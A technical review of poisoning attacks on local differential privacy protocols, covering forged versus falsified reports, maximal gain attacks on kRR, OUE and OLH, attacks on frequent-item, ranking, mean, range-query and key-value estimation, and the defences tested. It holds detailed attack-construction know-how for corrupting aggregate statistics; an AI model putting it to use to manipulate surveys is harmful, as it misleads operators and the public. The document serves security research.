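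Public rows give less protection to a single item, because every malicious client can choose the sign that favours it. At ε = 1, one forged report then counts as (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 2.2, honest votes for its target, which is only slightly better than OUE's 3.2. When the attacker has ten targets, a random row usually raises some of them and lowers others, so even the better sign adds only about 5 votes to their combined total on average, compared with 32 in OUE and 53 in kRR.

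The near-optimal protocol for gradients works in a similar way. Each client receives a random direction and returns one noisy bit, which indicates whether its gradient points towards that direction or away from it. For statistical queries, the protocol instead divides the clients at random into d groups, and each group answers only one query.

### When the attacker sees the random string first

Dividing clients into groups works well only if the attacker has to choose which clients to compromise before it knows the groups. With a million clients and 100 queries, each query gets a group of 10,000 clients. If the attacker compromises 1,000 clients in advance, about ten land in each group and make up 0.1 per cent of it. If it sees the groups first, it can compromise 1,000 clients in the same group, where they make up 10 per cent. The error on that query is a hundred times larger, although the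 other 99 answers remain accurate.

The table's guarantee for statistical queries therefore applies only to an attacker who chooses its clients before seeing the random string. That assumption fails if the assignment is already public when accounts are created, because an attacker can keep opening accounts and use only those that are assigned to the group it wants. The server can prevent this by drawing the string after registration closes.

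The guarantees for histograms, frequencies and gradients hold even if the attacker sees the string first, but the attacker can still gain something from seeing it. If an attacker has ten targets, about one random row in 512 has the same sign at all of them. At ε = 1, a malicious client with such a row can add about 22 votes to the targets' combined total, compared with an average of 5 for a client chosen at random.

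### Stronger attackers and shorter messages

The attackers in Cheu and colleagues' model choose their reports without seeing the honest ones. In *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021) considered an attacker who reads every honest message before deciding which ones to replace. They showed that the server cannot reliably tell two populations apart if the attacker can make one population's messages look like the other's by changing, on average, at most half the number of messages it is able to change.

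For frequencies, this again gives an error of order m√d/(εn), without the logarithmic factor that weakened the earlier lower bound. Cheu and colleagues' upper bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. Reading the honest messages first therefore gives the attacker little extra power over frequency estimates.

Acharya and colleagues also showed that short messages amplify an attack even when clients add no noise. Suppose each client can send only ℓ bits, too few to name one of d items. In their protocol, each client has a public random function that maps the d items to 2^ℓ values, and sends the value for its own item. Malicious clients can then cause an error of about (m/n)·√(d/2^ℓ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,024 items, they can cause about 16 times as much error with two-bit messages as with ten-bit messages, which are long enough to name any item.

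In this protocol, the attacker can lie about its data and still compute each report correctly, because nearly every value it might want to send is the correct output for some item. It only has to choose each client's false item after seeing that client's function. The usual m/n limit on false data assumes that the lies do not depend on the protocol's random choices, so it does not cover this attack.

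Cheu and colleagues' protocols mostly use one-bit reports, but shortening the reports to one bit does not worsen the order of the error when ε is 1 or below. One-bit messages alone would multiply the effect of an attack by about √(d/2), while local privacy already multiplies it by about √d/ε, which is larger at these values of ε.

### Groups of records, and corruption before the noise

Attacks do less damage when each client holds many records. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022) considers n data centres, such as hospitals, with b records each. Honest hospitals randomise every record separately, while m malicious ones send whatever they like. The malicious hospitals add an error of order m√d/(εn√b), which shrinks as b grows. With d = 100 items, ε = 0.5 and 1 per cent of hospitals malicious, this error is about 0.2 with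 one record per hospital and 0.002 with 10,000.

Large batches help because reports from an honest hospital average out to a predictable pattern, and the server can detect a batch that strays too far from it. This requires all honest hospitals to draw their patients from the same distribution, which they often don't. A children's hospital and a cancer centre would send very different reports even if both were honest. The guarantee also requires the number of hospitals to be at least proportional to the number of items.

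In Chhor and Sentenac's protocol, clients apply randomised response to each item separately, and the server uses an algorithm designed to resist malicious batches. The protocol does not need a public random string and also works when each client sends a single report, so a better calculation on the server can replace the public rows when estimating frequencies. Neither approach can reduce the error below the limit that Cheu and colleagues found.

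*On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) studies input poisoning, where the raw data is contaminated before clients randomise it. According to Chhor and Sentenac, the error in that setting is the sum of the error from privacy and the error from contamination. For the problems studied in that setting, estimating an average and the shape of a distribution, the ordinary private method is already robust to false data. If the attacker changes the reports after the noise step, the two errors no longer simply add up, and the ordinary method stops being robust.

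### Which assumptions matter

The most important assumption is that clients add the noise. If a trusted party adds it instead, as the shuffler does in Murakami and colleagues' work, attackers can only lie about their data. Cheu and colleagues note that cryptographic systems that simulate such a party can be just as resistant to attack.

The theorems for long lists assume that ε is below 1, so they have little bearing on Gboard's word discovery, which used ε = 10. A common relaxation of LDP allows the privacy guarantee to fail with a small probability δ, but Cheu and colleagues show that their attacks still work if δ is much smaller than 1/n.

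Cheu and colleagues excluded interactive protocols only "for simplicity", but some real systems, such as Gboard's word discovery, are interactive. The argument for yes/no data appears to extend to such systems if each client sends only one report, although they do not claim this. The server may choose a client's randomiser based on earlier reports, but that randomiser is still equivalent to randomised response followed by a step that ignores the data. A malicious client can still feed "yes" into that step.

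The argument for long lists is harder to extend because it requires a random half of the list that every randomiser reveals very little about. A server that learned something about this half in early rounds could choose later randomisers that reveal more about it.

Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, do allow interaction. In their model, each organisation holds many records and releases a summary with added noise, and it can use the summaries released before its own. If all organisations have the same number of records and the same privacy parameter, the errors due to privacy and contamination remain separate. If these differ between organisations, the two errors can interact, and in some cases a nearly optimal estimate uses only a small fraction of the data. The contamination occurs before the noise is added, so the results apply to input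 poisoning. Ng and colleagues describe attacks on the randomised reports as a stronger model, and their results do not settle whether interaction could reduce the extra factor of √d that attackers gain by forging reports on long lists.

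## How have attacks on counts and popularity lists been built, and how well do they work?

Cheu and colleagues proved how much damage forged reports can do, but an attacker who wants to promote certain items must also decide what each report should contain. Cao and colleagues solved this problem for three standard protocols and tested their solution in simulated surveys of up to about a million people. Later researchers adapted the idea to lists of frequent combinations and to rankings, where extra votes help the attacker only if they change an item's place.

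### Optimised local hashing

The three protocols are kRR, in which a client reports one item; OUE, in which it sends a row of bits, one for each possible item; and optimised local hashing (OLH), which is as accurate as OUE but needs much shorter reports.

1. The client picks a random hash function, which assigns every item on the list to one of a few values. The best number of values is e^ε + 1.
2. It looks up the value of its own item.
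3. It keeps that value about half the time and otherwise replaces it with one of the others.
4. It sends the name of the hash function and the resulting value.

The server counts the report towards every item that the function assigns to that value. At ε = 1, the formula gives 3.7 values, which Cao and colleagues round up to four. A report on a list of 100 items then counts towards about 25 of them. This makes each report ambiguous, but every client uses a different function, so only the client's true item gains support consistently. The reports are short, but the server has to do extra computation to evaluate each client's function on the whole list.

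### Three attacks and their gains

In the random perturbed-value attack, each fake client sends a valid report chosen at random. In the random item attack, which is input poisoning, it picks a target at random, then encodes and randomises it as the protocol prescribes. In the maximal gain attack, it sends the report that would help the targets most.

Suppose there are r targets, and fake clients make up a share β of all clients. Cao and colleagues define the overall gain G as the expected rise in the targets' estimated frequencies, added together. Their result can be written as

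G = β · [(A − rq)/(p − q) − f_T].

Here p and q are the probabilities from the debiasing formula, and f_T is the targets' combined true frequency among honest clients. A is the average number of targets that a forged report counts towards. The server subtracts rq, the number of targets an honest report would count towards by chance.

Once the attacker has its accounts and its targets, it controls only A. It can maximise A separately for each fake client, so the optimisation is simple. In kRR, a report names one item, so A can't exceed 1, and the client can name any target. In OUE, the client marks all r targets. In OLH, it looks for a hash function that assigns all the targets to the same value, then sends that value. Many reports are equally good, and Cao and colleagues choose among them at random.

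Substituting each protocol's probabilities gives the following gains.

| Attack | kRR | OUE | OLH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbed value | β(r/d − f_T) | β(r − f_T) | −βf_T |
| Random item | β(1 − f_T) | β(1 − f_T) | β(1 − f_T) |
| Maximal gain | β(1 − f_T) + β(d − r)/(e^ε − 1) | β(2r − f_T) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1) | β(2r − f_T) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1) |

The random item attack gains the same amount in every protocol and at every ε, because debiasing corrects for the noise in fake clients' reports as it does for honest ones. Random reports are effective against OUE because a row of bits set by coin flips gives every target a full vote on average. In OLH, a random report supports exactly as many targets as would be expected by chance, so it only dilutes the honest votes.

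The gain from the maximal gain attack doubles when the share of fake clients doubles, grows as ε shrinks, and hardly depends on the targets' true popularity. In OUE and OLH, the gain is proportional to the number of targets and does not depend on the length of the list. In kRR, it grows with the length of the list and falls slightly with each additional target.

The protocols differ most when there is one target on a long list. With 1,024 items, ε = 1 and 5 per cent fake clients, the formula gives a gain of about 16 percentage points in OUE and OLH, and about 2,980 points in kRR. An estimate above 100 per cent would be obviously false, but an attacker can avoid this by using fewer fake clients. In a survey of a million people, a gain of 16 points would take about 265 fake clients under kRR and more than 50,000 under OUE or OLH.

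### Measured gains

Cao and colleagues ran their experiments on one synthetic dataset and two real ones. The synthetic dataset had a million users and 1,024 items, a few very popular and most rare. One real dataset contained 548,868 alarm calls to the San Francisco Fire Department, with 244 response units as the items. The other came from the 2017 US census data and covered 389,894 people in 102 cities.

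The following table shows the combined gain in percentage points for ten target cities in the census data, at ε = 1 with 5 per cent fake clients. The figures for the random item attack come from the formula.

| Attack | kRR | OUE | OLH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbed value | 0.2 | 50 | −0.2 |
| Random item | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximal gain | 272 | 158 | 118 |

Forging the reports therefore gained between 24 and 55 times as much as lying about the data. Anyone who checked the results would notice, because real frequencies cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points, and under kRR the estimates for the other 92 cities would add up to about minus 170 per cent. A more careful attacker could create only 390 fake clients, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Under kRR, these would still raise the combined estimate for the ten cities by about 5.4 points, roughly twice the standard deviation of the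 noise from honest clients' reports. The same fake clients would gain only 0.1 points by lying about where they live.

The measured gain for OLH is a quarter below the theoretical 158 points because the formula assumes that the attacker always finds a hash function that maps every target to the same value. Cao and colleagues tried 1,000 random functions for each fake client and kept the best. With four possible hash values, only one function in about 262,000 maps all ten targets to the same value, and the best of 1,000 usually maps about eight of them to the same value. With five targets, one function in 256 maps them all to the same value, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the gain approaches the theoretical figure after several hundred tries.

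However, a thousand tries is a low limit, since an ordinary computer could make the 262,000 needed for ten targets. It is therefore probably safer for the server's operator to plan for the theoretical gain. Each further target multiplies the work by four, so twenty targets would take about 270 billion tries per report.

The server can prevent this search by assigning the hash functions itself, a version that *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* also considers. The attacker can then choose only the value, so it picks the one that the most targets hash to. With ten targets and four values, about four targets share that value on average. One forged report then adds about 7.5 votes to the targets' combined total, compared with more than 30 when the attacker finds a function that hashes all ten targets to the same value.

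The attacker may also have to give up some gain to avoid detection, since thousands of OUE reports that all mark the same ten items form an obvious pattern. Cao and colleagues tried marking only a random subset of the targets in each report. This greatly reduces the gain, because the server subtracts the marks it expects by chance. At ε = 1, a report that marks five of ten targets promotes them no more than one filled in by tossing coins. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* describes another way to hide the attack, which is to vary the total number of marks between forged reports as it varies between honest ones. The attacker loses no gain this way as long as every report contains enough marks to cover all the targets.

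### Why a search in rounds is fragile

A server can find the most popular items on a very long list by building them up piece by piece, as Gboard's word discovery does, instead of estimating every item's frequency. Cao and colleagues attacked one such protocol, the prefix-extending method (PEM), which writes each item as a string of bits and divides the clients into groups.

With 1,024 items, each item is ten bits long. If the server wants the top twenty and has ten groups, the first group reports the first six bits of its items through OLH. The server keeps the twenty most popular of the 64 possible prefixes. Later groups report longer prefixes, and the server considers only those that extend a prefix on its current list. The published heavy hitters come from the last list.

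In each round, the attacker targets the beginnings of the items it wants to promote. With about 5 per cent fake clients, the maximal gain attack pushed all ten of its targets into the top twenty on all three datasets. The same share of fake clients could also push ten targets into the top fifteen, or fifteen targets into the top twenty. Changing ε or the number of groups made almost no difference. The two random attacks promoted no targets, even with 10 per cent fake clients.

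Input poisoning probably failed because the votes it adds barely exceed the noise. If 10 per cent of clients divide their votes among ten targets, each target receives about one percentage point. Each group contains only a tenth of the clients, so the noise in its estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 1 point on these datasets, and a target has to survive that noise in every round. Even so, it would not have been surprising if one or two targets had succeeded by chance. Forged reports from 5 per cent of clients add about 12 points to each target, far more than the noise.

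Searching in rounds also makes errors permanent. When the server drops a prefix, later groups can no longer vote for any item that begins with it, however popular the item is. Each forged prefix that takes a place on the list can therefore eliminate several genuine items. An attacker can remove an item by succeeding in only one round, but to promote an item it has to keep it on the list in every round.

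Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, tested an attack that removes items from PEM's list. To push ten targets out of the top twenty, the attacker has to raise twenty other items above them, namely the ten non-targets already on the list and the ten strongest items just outside it. Removing all the targets from the list took about 1 per cent fake clients on a synthetic dataset and about 5 per cent on two real ones. The paper refers to promotion at one point when describing the results, but the attack it defines is removal.

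### Baskets of items

In many surveys, each client holds a set of items, such as the products in a shopping basket or the pages visited on a news site. The server may want a list of the most frequent single items or of the most frequent combinations, called itemsets. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Frequent Itemset Mining Protocols* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who tries to remove as many true entries as possible from such a list and does not care which false ones appear on it.

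One of the protocols they attacked, SVIM, finds the k most frequent single items with three groups of clients.

1. Clients in the first group each report one item from their set. The server keeps the 2k most popular as candidates.
2. Clients in the second group report how many candidates their sets contain. The server takes the 90th percentile of these numbers as a standard length, L.
3. Clients in the third group add dummy items until their sets of candidates reach length L, then report one entry at random. The server multiplies the counts by L to correct for this and publishes the top k.

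All the reports also go through a randomiser, kRR or OLH depending on the settings.

The attacker can interfere in each step. In the second step, it inflates L by claiming long sets. Tong and colleagues explain that this is easier than reducing L. Against 100 honest reports, the attacker would need 900 false ones to pull the 90th percentile down to a value of its choice, but only 11 to push it up. In the third step, a larger L makes honest clients add more dummies, so fewer of their reports name a real item, while a forged report always names a target. The server multiplies both kinds of report by the larger L. False reports from one group therefore change the computation that honest clients perform in another.

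The attacker also has to choose its targets well. Spoiling a top-32 list takes the fewest votes when the attacker promotes items that nearly made it. To insert ten of them, the attacker takes the items in places 33 to 42 and lifts each one above the item in 23rd place, the highest-ranked of the ten it wants to displace. It adds up the votes this takes and chooses the largest number of targets it has enough votes to promote. When a report can support several targets, the attacker builds each new report around the target that is furthest behind.

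This requires some knowledge of the true frequencies. Tong and colleagues first assume that the attacker knows them exactly, as a competitor might after running a similar survey. They then consider an attacker who sees only the data of the clients they control, and another who intercepts honest clients' noisy reports. The attack worked almost as well with data from 10 per cent of clients as with full knowledge, but it was weaker with 1 per cent because the attacker chose worse targets.

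The experiments used a synthetic dataset, sales records from more than half a million users, and clicks from more than a million visitors to a Hungarian news site. With ε = 4, k = 32 and about 3 per cent malicious clients, the share of the true top 32 that SVIM found fell from 97 to 30 per cent on the sales data and from 82 to 23 per cent on the news data. Under attack, an older protocol, LDPMiner, found less than 10 per cent on all three datasets. Its final step uses rows of marks, so each forged report can support every target. When less than 1 per cent of clients were malicious, none of the attacks seriously damaged SVIM's results.

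The maximal gain attack was much less effective against SVIM on the real data when its targets were chosen at random. Item frequencies in that data vary widely, so a random target is usually too far behind to reach the list even with the extra votes.

The related protocol SVSM finds combinations of items by first running SVIM, then building candidates only from the items on SVIM's top-k list. If an attack displaces bread from the list, the server can no longer find any combination that includes bread, such as bread and butter. PEM has the same weakness, but with prefixes instead of items.

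A third protocol, FIML, gives the attacker less freedom in its final step. The server picks a random candidate for each client, and the client can report only whether that candidate is among its top items. At ε = 4, a forged yes counts for just 2 per cent more than an honest one. Clients still choose what to report in the earlier step, when the server draws up the list of candidates, and that step remained vulnerable.

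### Does stronger privacy protect the list?

Tong and colleagues found that SVIM and LDPMiner lost a smaller fraction of their accuracy at small ε, and they suggest that stronger privacy may make these protocols more robust. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that a smaller ε always gives the attacker a larger gain, but the two groups measure different things. Tong and colleagues divide the loss of accuracy by the accuracy without an attack, and at small ε the noise alone has already made much of the list wrong. On the news data, their attack sometimes even improved LDPMiner's score when ε was small. A protocol is not secure just because noise has left it little accuracy to lose, so their result does not give the server a reason to add noise.

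Their experiments also partly compare input and output poisoning. Malicious clients could invent their sets but had to randomise them honestly, as if cryptography enforced the protocol. For LDPMiner and FIML, this limited the damage better than the other defences tested. For SVIM and SVSM, a simple filter on suspicious reports worked better. With 10 per cent malicious clients, no defence gave satisfactory results, so enough clients can still ruin a list with false data alone.

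Forging reports helps an attacker less here than in Cao and colleagues' experiments, partly because ε = 4 adds much less noise than ε = 1. With 64 candidates, a forged kRR report counts for only about two honest ones, or slightly more once the dummy items are included. A client that lies about its data can also claim a set full of targets, so that its unmodified software never draws a dummy, and it can lie about the length of its set. Most of the attacks on SVIM's design are therefore possible without modifying the randomiser.

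### Changing the order

Zhan and colleagues studied rankings of whole lists, where every position may matter. Their main attacker wants to push certain items down, for example to make a disease look less common than others. It cannot remove honest votes, so it has to raise other items above the targets. They measure success by counting the pairs in which an item that ranked below a target ends up above it.

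A vote counts only if it changes the order, so the attacker calculates what each change would cost. If n_t honest clients hold the target and n_a hold the rival, the number of forged reports needed to close the gap is, on average,

(p − q)(n_t − n_a).

The factor p − q appears because the honest clients' noise shrinks the difference between the items. In a kRR survey with 100 items and ε = 1, a lead of 10,000 clients shrinks to about 169 reports. An attacker can therefore close the gap with about 169 forged reports, but would need about 10,000 clients if they lied about their data and then randomised honestly.

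Trying every way of distributing the fake clients among the rivals would take far too long, so the attacker proceeds greedily. It finds the rival that needs the fewest fake reports to overtake a target, assigns it just that many, recalculates what each rival needs, and repeats. Once a rival has overtaken all the targets, further reports for it are wasted. In OUE, each fake report marks as many items as an honest report does on average, choosing the rivals that need the fewest reports. In OLH, the attacker searches for a hash value that covers many such rivals and none of the targets.

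Zhan and colleagues compared this attack with two baselines on synthetic data, census ages and recent San Francisco fire calls. Fake clients choose random rivals in both baselines, but they randomise honestly in input poisoning and forge their reports in output poisoning. The planned attack did at least as well as output poisoning, which generally beat input poisoning. When the goal was to push items down, input poisoning achieved little at any ε tested, from 0.5 to 6. Output poisoning also achieved little in OLH, because reports that support a random rival often support some of the targets too.

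Planning matters less when the attacker wants to raise a few items. In the synthetic data at ε = 1, ten targets had about 1,000 kRR reports each, and the most frequent item was only 109 reports ahead. With 5 per cent fake clients, the attacker could give each target 500 extra reports, so dividing them evenly was enough to put all ten at the top. The planned attack was no better than random forging until ε rose above about 3. A higher ε means less noise, which preserves more of the most frequent item's lead, so it again matters how the attacker divides the reports. Input poisoning also improved as ε increased, but it remained weaker than forging.

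The attacker needs an estimate of each item's frequency, which it could get from earlier published results or by compromising some genuine clients. With only noisy published frequencies, it still achieved at least 90 per cent of the gain it would have had with exact ones. An attacker that knew only the previous ranking, and assumed that frequencies fell evenly from first place to last, achieved at least 80 per cent. Regularly publishing a popularity list therefore gives an attacker most of the information it needs to attack the next one.

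The formula for the number of reports a rival needs to overtake its target predicts only the average gap between them, so a rival that receives exactly that number succeeds only about half the time. Zhan and colleagues tried adding a safety margin to each allocation. More of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker had enough reports for fewer attempts, and the total gain stayed about the same.

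## What can false reports do to averages, ranges, key-value data and graphs?

An attacker who targets a popularity list usually wants more votes for its own items. With numerical data, it has more possible aims. It may want to move an average income to a particular figure, make an age group look larger than it is, or make an app look both popular and well rated. Debiasing again gives a false report extra weight. The server also processes many of these statistics further, which can increase or reduce the false report's effect.

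### Steering a mean and a variance

Li and colleagues study an attacker who wants to set a mean and a variance to chosen values. In their example, a company surveys its customers' incomes, and a rival wants the company to underestimate them.

The attacks target two randomisers, both of which first rescale every value to lie between −1 and 1. In stochastic rounding, the client sends either +1 or −1, and a higher value makes +1 more likely. At ε = 1, the server multiplies each report by about 2.16 to correct for the noise. In the piecewise mechanism, the client sends a number from a wider range, −4.1 to 4.1 at ε = 1, and a higher value makes higher numbers more likely. The server can estimate the variance as well as the mean by having half the clients randomise their values and the other half randomise the squares.

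The largest report the server will accept limits what one malicious client can do. *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this limit and for the noise in an honest report, and the following figures come from those formulas. A client that lies only about its data can contribute at most 1 on average.

| ε | Stochastic rounding: largest report | Stochastic rounding: noise variance | Piecewise: largest report | Piecewise: noise variance |
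|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 401 | 40 | 533 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.31 | 0.24 |

At ε = 4 the piecewise mechanism is much more accurate, but it still lets an attacker send larger false values. A third common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution. It sets no limit on the size of a report, because an honest client could in principle send any number.

To hit a chosen mean, the attacker calculates the total its clients must report. Suppose 45,000 genuine clients and 5,000 fake ones report their values through stochastic rounding at ε = 1. The true mean is 0 and the attacker wants the estimate to be 0.1. After rescaling, the fake reports must total 5,000, so 3,655 fake clients send +1 and 1,345 send −1. If the fake clients instead claimed the value 1 and randomised honestly, they would also send 3,655 reports of +1 on average, but the number would vary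 by about 31 from one survey to the next. Forging the reports removes that variation. It also allows a larger shift, since 5,000 reports of +1 would raise the estimated mean to 0.22.

For this calculation, the attacker needs the number of genuine clients, the sum of their values and the sum of their squared values. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker can take these from earlier published results or estimate them by compromising a few genuine clients. In their experiments, the attacker used a sample of 1,000.

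One dataset contains 83,130 daily mileages of New York taxis, with a mean of −0.022 and a variance of 0.34 after rescaling. With about one fake client for every ten genuine ones, the attacker aimed for a mean of 0.06 and a variance of 0.33. The attacker's estimate of the sum of the values was 18 per cent off, but the server still obtained a mean of 0.056 and a variance of 0.329.

False data could not have produced that mean and variance. To raise the mean to 0.06, the fake clients would have to claim values averaging about 0.9, which would push the variance to at least 0.37. An attacker who forges reports avoids this because different clients report the values and the squares. The attacker can report values that average 0.9 and squares that average only 0.26, although no real data could have both averages.

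Where both attacks could reach the target, forging was more precise. On the taxi data, it reduced the mean squared distance from the target mean by about 30 per cent, and across the datasets it reduced the corresponding figure for the variance by up to half. For the mean, Li and colleagues' error formulas imply a reduction of only about a tenth, because forging removes only the fake clients' own noise and they send about a tenth of the reports. Each result averages 100 runs, so chance may explain part of the gap between the observed and expected reductions.

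### Does stronger privacy help or hinder the attacker?

Cao and colleagues found that a smaller ε makes attacks more damaging, as did Cheu and colleagues. Li and colleagues found the opposite. They proved that their attack comes closer to its target mean as ε grows, and their experiments showed the same for the variance. They call this "security-privacy consistency", in contrast to the usual trade-off between security and privacy.

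The two findings are compatible because the attackers have different goals. Cao and colleagues' attacker wants to raise an estimate as far as possible, and a smaller ε helps by giving each forged report more weight. When the attacker instead wants the estimate to equal a particular number, as in Li and colleagues' work, noise from honest clients, which the attacker cannot control, moves the estimate away from that number.

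Both effects appear in the taxi data under stochastic rounding. At ε = 1, the attacker could push the mean from −0.022 to as much as 0.18, while the honest clients' noise has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The attacker can therefore easily reach the target of 0.06 and will usually land close to it. At ε = 0.1, the attacker could push the mean to 1.8, past the scale's maximum of 1. But the noise now has a standard deviation of about 0.09, more than the distance the attacker wanted to move the mean.

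When ε is small, the noise and the maximum shift an attacker can cause both grow in proportion to 1/ε. Strengthening privacy by lowering ε therefore hardly changes how visible the attack is against the noise. With N clients, a share β of them malicious, the ratio of the maximum shift to the noise is roughly β√N, ignoring the split into two groups. A larger survey helps an attacker who wants precision, because it reduces the noise but not the maximum shift.

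Li and colleagues report that the attack still works at ε = 0.1. On a dataset of pay to retired employees in San Francisco, their result was within 2.2 per cent of the target mean. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker wanted to move the mean only from −0.87 to −0.86, or about 1.2 per cent. By the formula for stochastic rounding, the noise in a single survey of this size would be about 0.08, eight times the intended change. The 2.2 per cent presumably comes from averaging the 100 runs, which a real attacker could not do.

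A server operator therefore gains little by lowering ε as a defence. As with popularity lists, the added noise also makes the honest result less accurate, and it helps an attacker who only wants a higher average. Raising ε reduces how far an attacker can move the mean. At ε = 4, a forged report under stochastic rounding can move it only 4 per cent further than false data can.

### Shifting a whole distribution

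A server may estimate the full distribution of incomes or ages instead of an average. *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested five protocols against an attacker who tries to shift the estimated distribution as far as possible towards its upper end.

Four of the protocols (kRR, OUE, OLH and Cheu and colleagues' protocol with rows of random signs) divide the range of values into bins, often 32, and estimate the share of clients in each bin with the methods used for lists of items. Noise makes some of the estimates negative, and they rarely add up to exactly 100 per cent. To correct this, a step called Norm-Sub shifts every estimate up or down by the same amount and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 100 per cent.

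Li and colleagues measured how much each attack shifted the distribution, counting both how many clients appeared to move and how far. They divided this by the shift caused by false data, where the same malicious clients all claim the highest value but randomise it honestly. A ratio above 1 means that forging the reports shifts the distribution more than false data does.

The hash-based protocols were again more robust when the server assigned the hash functions. A reported value that supports the top bin then also supports bins elsewhere in the range, which shifts the distribution back toward lower values.

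The 2024 study also found that hashing to a larger number of values makes a protocol less robust. The debiasing formula explains much of this. If each function has g possible values, a forged report adds

(e^ε + g − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

honest votes to a bin it supports. At ε = 1, that is 2.2 votes for two values, 3.3 for four and 10.3 for sixteen. More values also mean that each one covers fewer bins, so the attacker wastes less support on bins it doesn't want. An operator who chooses g only for accuracy could overlook both effects.

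The fifth protocol, Square Wave, randomises the client's value without first dividing it into bins. On a scale from 0 to 1 and at ε = 1, the client sends a number within 0.26 of its true value 58 per cent of the time, and otherwise a number from the rest of the range from −0.26 to 1.26. The server then searches for the distribution that best explains all the reports. It refines its estimate repeatedly, each time averaging neighbouring parts of the distribution to keep it smooth.

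This smoothing flattens isolated peaks, so it protected Square Wave against an attack that tried to fill only the highest bin. Li and colleagues therefore also tried spreading the false reports over the upper part of the range. Square Wave and the protocols with server-assigned hash functions still did better than the protocols in which clients chose their own hash functions.

All the protocols became more robust as ε increased, which fits the usual trade-off when an attacker wants the largest possible shift. Li and colleagues say that forged reports lose their advantage over false data at a reasonably large ε, such as ε = 1. This can hardly be true of every protocol they tested, because in kRR with 32 bins, a forged report at ε = 1 still counts as much as 19 honest votes for the highest bin.

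### How a range query can enlarge a falsehood

If the server answered a range query, such as what share of clients are aged 30 to 45, by adding up the estimates for each age, it would also add up their noise. Range-query protocols therefore also collect reports about broader groups and adjust the estimates to agree with each other. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* describes attacks on two such protocols: AHEAD, which arranges the groups in a tree, and HDG, which arranges them in grids.

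Both protocols use Norm-Sub, which helps the attacker. Suppose clients are spread evenly over sixteen age bands and report through OUE at ε = 1. The attacker wants to inflate the estimate for a range of four bands, which truly contains 25 per cent of the clients. Fake clients make up 10 per cent of the total. Each fake client marks all four target bands and fills in the others at random, imitating the noise in an honest client's report.

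Before any correction, the estimates for the four target bands are about 37 per cent each and add up to 149 per cent. The other twelve bands have 5.6 per cent each, or 67.5 per cent together. If the server divided every estimate by the total, the target range would get 69 per cent. Norm-Sub instead subtracts 12.3 points from every band and sets negative results to zero. This leaves 25 per cent in each target band and nothing in the others, so the server publishes that everyone is in the target range. False data from the same clients would have raised the result to only 32.5 per cent.

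Norm-Sub also hides the attack from anyone who looks only at the final figures, because it turns an impossible raw estimate of 149 per cent into a possible one of 100 per cent.

### Keeping the story consistent

Making the estimates for broad and narrow ranges agree can weaken an attack. AHEAD starts with broad ranges and splits them into narrower ones, using different clients at each level. It then replaces each broad range's estimate with a weighted average of that estimate and the sum of the estimates for the narrower ranges inside it. If a range has two parts, its own estimate gets two-thirds of the weight. An attacker who adds a total of 30 points to the parts but leaves the broad range alone therefore raises the broad range's final estimate by only 10 points. Adding 30 points at both levels raises it by the full 30.

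The reports also determine the shape of the tree, because AHEAD splits a range only if enough clients seem to be in it. In the experiments, an attack that ignored the tree's upper levels did poorly because the server never split the tree finely enough around the target for the attacker to exploit. Attacks worked better when fake clients supported the whole path from the top of the tree down to the target.

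At each level, the attacker ranks the ranges by how much they contribute to the final answer. The 2025 paper proves that in the best plan, every fake client marks the ranges at the top of the ranking, none marks those at the bottom, and at most one range in between gets marks from only some of them. The attacker tries each plan of this form on a simulated server and keeps the best. Because the attacker does not know the real data, it assumes that honest clients are spread evenly.

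HDG answers questions about several attributes at once, such as how many people fall within both an age band and an income band. It builds one grid for each attribute and one for each pair of attributes, and a separate group of clients reports on each grid through OLH. Several grids then cover the same age band, and the server replaces their estimates with a weighted average. If three grids had equal weight, an error of 30 points caused by false reports in one of them would shrink to 10.

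To avoid this, the attacker looks for a hash function and a value for each grid that meet three conditions:

- They support enough cells for the total to survive Norm-Sub.
- All the supported cells are inside the target range.
- The supported cells are distributed over the age bands in nearly the same way in every grid that includes age, and likewise for the other attributes.

If such a combination exists for every grid, the server concludes that all clients are in the target range. The proof assumes that the server averages and normalises only once. The real protocol repeats both steps several times. Each further round lowered the false result, but most of the damage from the first round remained.

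The main experiments used about 166,000 records of Black Friday purchases, with ε = 1 and 10 per cent fake clients. A fake client influenced the answer five to ten times as much as a normal one. That is close to the maximum for this share of fake clients, which is ten and would mean raising an answer from 0 to 100 per cent. In practice, 15 per cent fake clients was roughly enough for full control of HDG, although a cautious calculation suggested about 30 per cent.

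On trees, a simple version of the maximal gain attack that marked every range inside the target did almost as well as the planned attack when there were many fake clients. The planned attack was better when there were few, and it needed fewer marks. On grids, the planned attack was consistently better. Both planned attacks became weaker as ε increased.

The 2025 paper also tested the attacks on three other protocols. The tree attack was nearly as effective against one that processes its estimates much as AHEAD does. It had the least effect on a protocol without Norm-Sub, which the paper takes as further evidence that this step magnifies the attack. But each client in that protocol also sends only one bit, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to Norm-Sub.

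### One report, two statistics

In key-value data, each client holds a set of keys and a number for each key, such as the apps on a phone and the owner's rating of each app. The server estimates how many clients have each key and the key's average value. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Key-Value Data*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who wants both figures to be high, for example to get a malicious app recommended to more people.

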